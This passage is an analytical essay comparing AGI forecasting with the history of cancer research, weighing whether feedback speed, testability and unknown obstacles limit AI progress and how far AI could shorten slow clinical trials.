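Earlier crash programs did better when researchers knew the mechanism, had a single test of success, could divide the work, and learned quickly when something had failed. AI research meets these conditions only in part.

AI researchers know a mechanism in the limited sense that they have a recipe for improving their systems and can often predict the loss it will produce. They cannot explain most of what happens inside a trained model or predict which abilities will appear. Doctors were in a similar position when they cured childhood leukemia with combinations of drugs before anyone knew which genes caused it. A working recipe is very useful, but nobody can prove that this one leads to AGI.

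No single test can settle whether someone has built AGI. A model could pass every existing exam and still fail at work that the exams leave out. Even loss, the simplest measure, depends on how a model splits up text, so companies cannot easily use it to compare their models. Narrower goals have better tests. A computer can check a proof or run a program, which helps explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming.

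AI research divides fairly well among teams. One team can improve a model's design while another writes training tasks, and the gains often multiply. The teams eventually have to combine their improvements in a large training run, and some improvements that work in a small model may fail in a large one.

Feedback is the check that AI passes most clearly, at least for tasks a computer can score. Feedback is slower for a business decision or a scientific hypothesis, which may take months or years to test in the real world. An AI company cannot tell quickly whether its model is good at choosing a ten-year research strategy.

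The effort to automate AI research is in a much better position than cancer research was in 1971, because it has a known method, fairly clear tests of the parts, and quick results. Full AGI is in a weaker position, since it includes all the tasks that are hard to score.

### An unknown obstacle, or an outdated comparison?

People who expect an unknown obstacle to AGI can point out that cancer research also had encouraging early results. Targeted drugs shrank many melanomas quickly, but most patients soon relapsed. The speed of progress on the easy part of a problem does not show how hard the rest will be. AI's clearest gains are in work that computers can check, and some of its recent speed-up may be a one-time benefit from reasoning training or from clearing a backlog. If most cognitive work gives slower and vaguer feedback, progress could stall after AI has become superhuman at mathematics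 and programming.

Critics of this argument reply that forecasters should rely on historical comparisons only when they have no better evidence. In 1971 nobody could measure how close a cure was, so the long record of failure was among the best evidence available. AI forecasters can track progress on several measures, and it has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The speed of progress surprised the forecasters who had studied the question most closely. Anyone who still expects a delay like the one in cancer research should be able to say what will cause it and when it will become visible.

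That demand is partly unfair, because nobody can yet name an unknown obstacle. METR was also looking only about a year ahead, was not confident, and could not publish its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. But the reply is strong for short-term forecasts. The cancer analogy would rule out largely automated AI research in the next year or two only if an obstacle appeared very soon in the area where feedback is best and measured progress is fastest. That could happen, but the history of cancer gives little reason to expect it.

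The analogy applies better to AGI as a whole, since a forecaster has to extrapolate from tasks with quick, clear answers to tasks without them. Lifland and colleagues seem to allow for some of this difficulty. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year at 65 percent at most. One could reasonably go lower. Unlike a tumor, however, an automated researcher might itself remove the obstacle.

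### What AI can and cannot shorten in cancer research

AI has revived promises of major progress against cancer by a set date. In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that two new supercomputers could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions in "the next five or eight years" (Fortune, 2025). Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded program in precision oncology, thought AI and large data sets could make "a massive dent" in that time but that AI alone would not solve cancer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that AI might find a cure with ten gigawatts of computing power, but gave no date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that most people find such talk deceptive and that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises, according to the news outlet Transformer.

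Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds cancer research back. AI already helps to find drug targets, design molecules, predict toxicity, read scans and plan clinical trials, but it cannot make a disease progress faster in the patients testing a drug. Covid vaccines are a poor counterexample because the infection runs its course in about two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades.

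The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, so Javorsky goes too far in describing cancer mortality as largely flat. The argument may also understate the importance of intelligence. Most of imatinib's 41-year history came before any patient took the drug, and scientists were often held up by the lack of an idea or a technique. If AI can supply these sooner, it could shorten the longest part of the process.

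Javorsky has a stronger argument about testing. According to the essay, 97 percent of treatments that cure mice fail in people, so it takes about 33 such treatments to get one that works. Better prediction that raised the success rate from 3 to 6 percent would halve that number. This would save a great deal of money and spare many patients useless drugs, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

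In 2024 Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. To fit 50 years into 5, the steps that nobody can speed up must take less than 5 years in total, even if AI does everything else instantly. That is conceivable for drugs against advanced leukemia, where blood counts show within months whether a treatment works, but not for early prostate cancer if researchers have to wait for deaths, as they did in one 18-year trial.

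For slow cancers, the best hope of shortening the wait for results is an early sign that reliably predicts survival. Javorsky calls finding and validating such signs the most valuable technical problem in medicine. AI could look for them in the records and stored samples of patients doctors have already followed for decades, so for some cancers much of the waiting may already be done. But a sign that predicted survival with older drugs might mislead with a new one that works differently, and researchers would have to follow at least some patients for years to find out.
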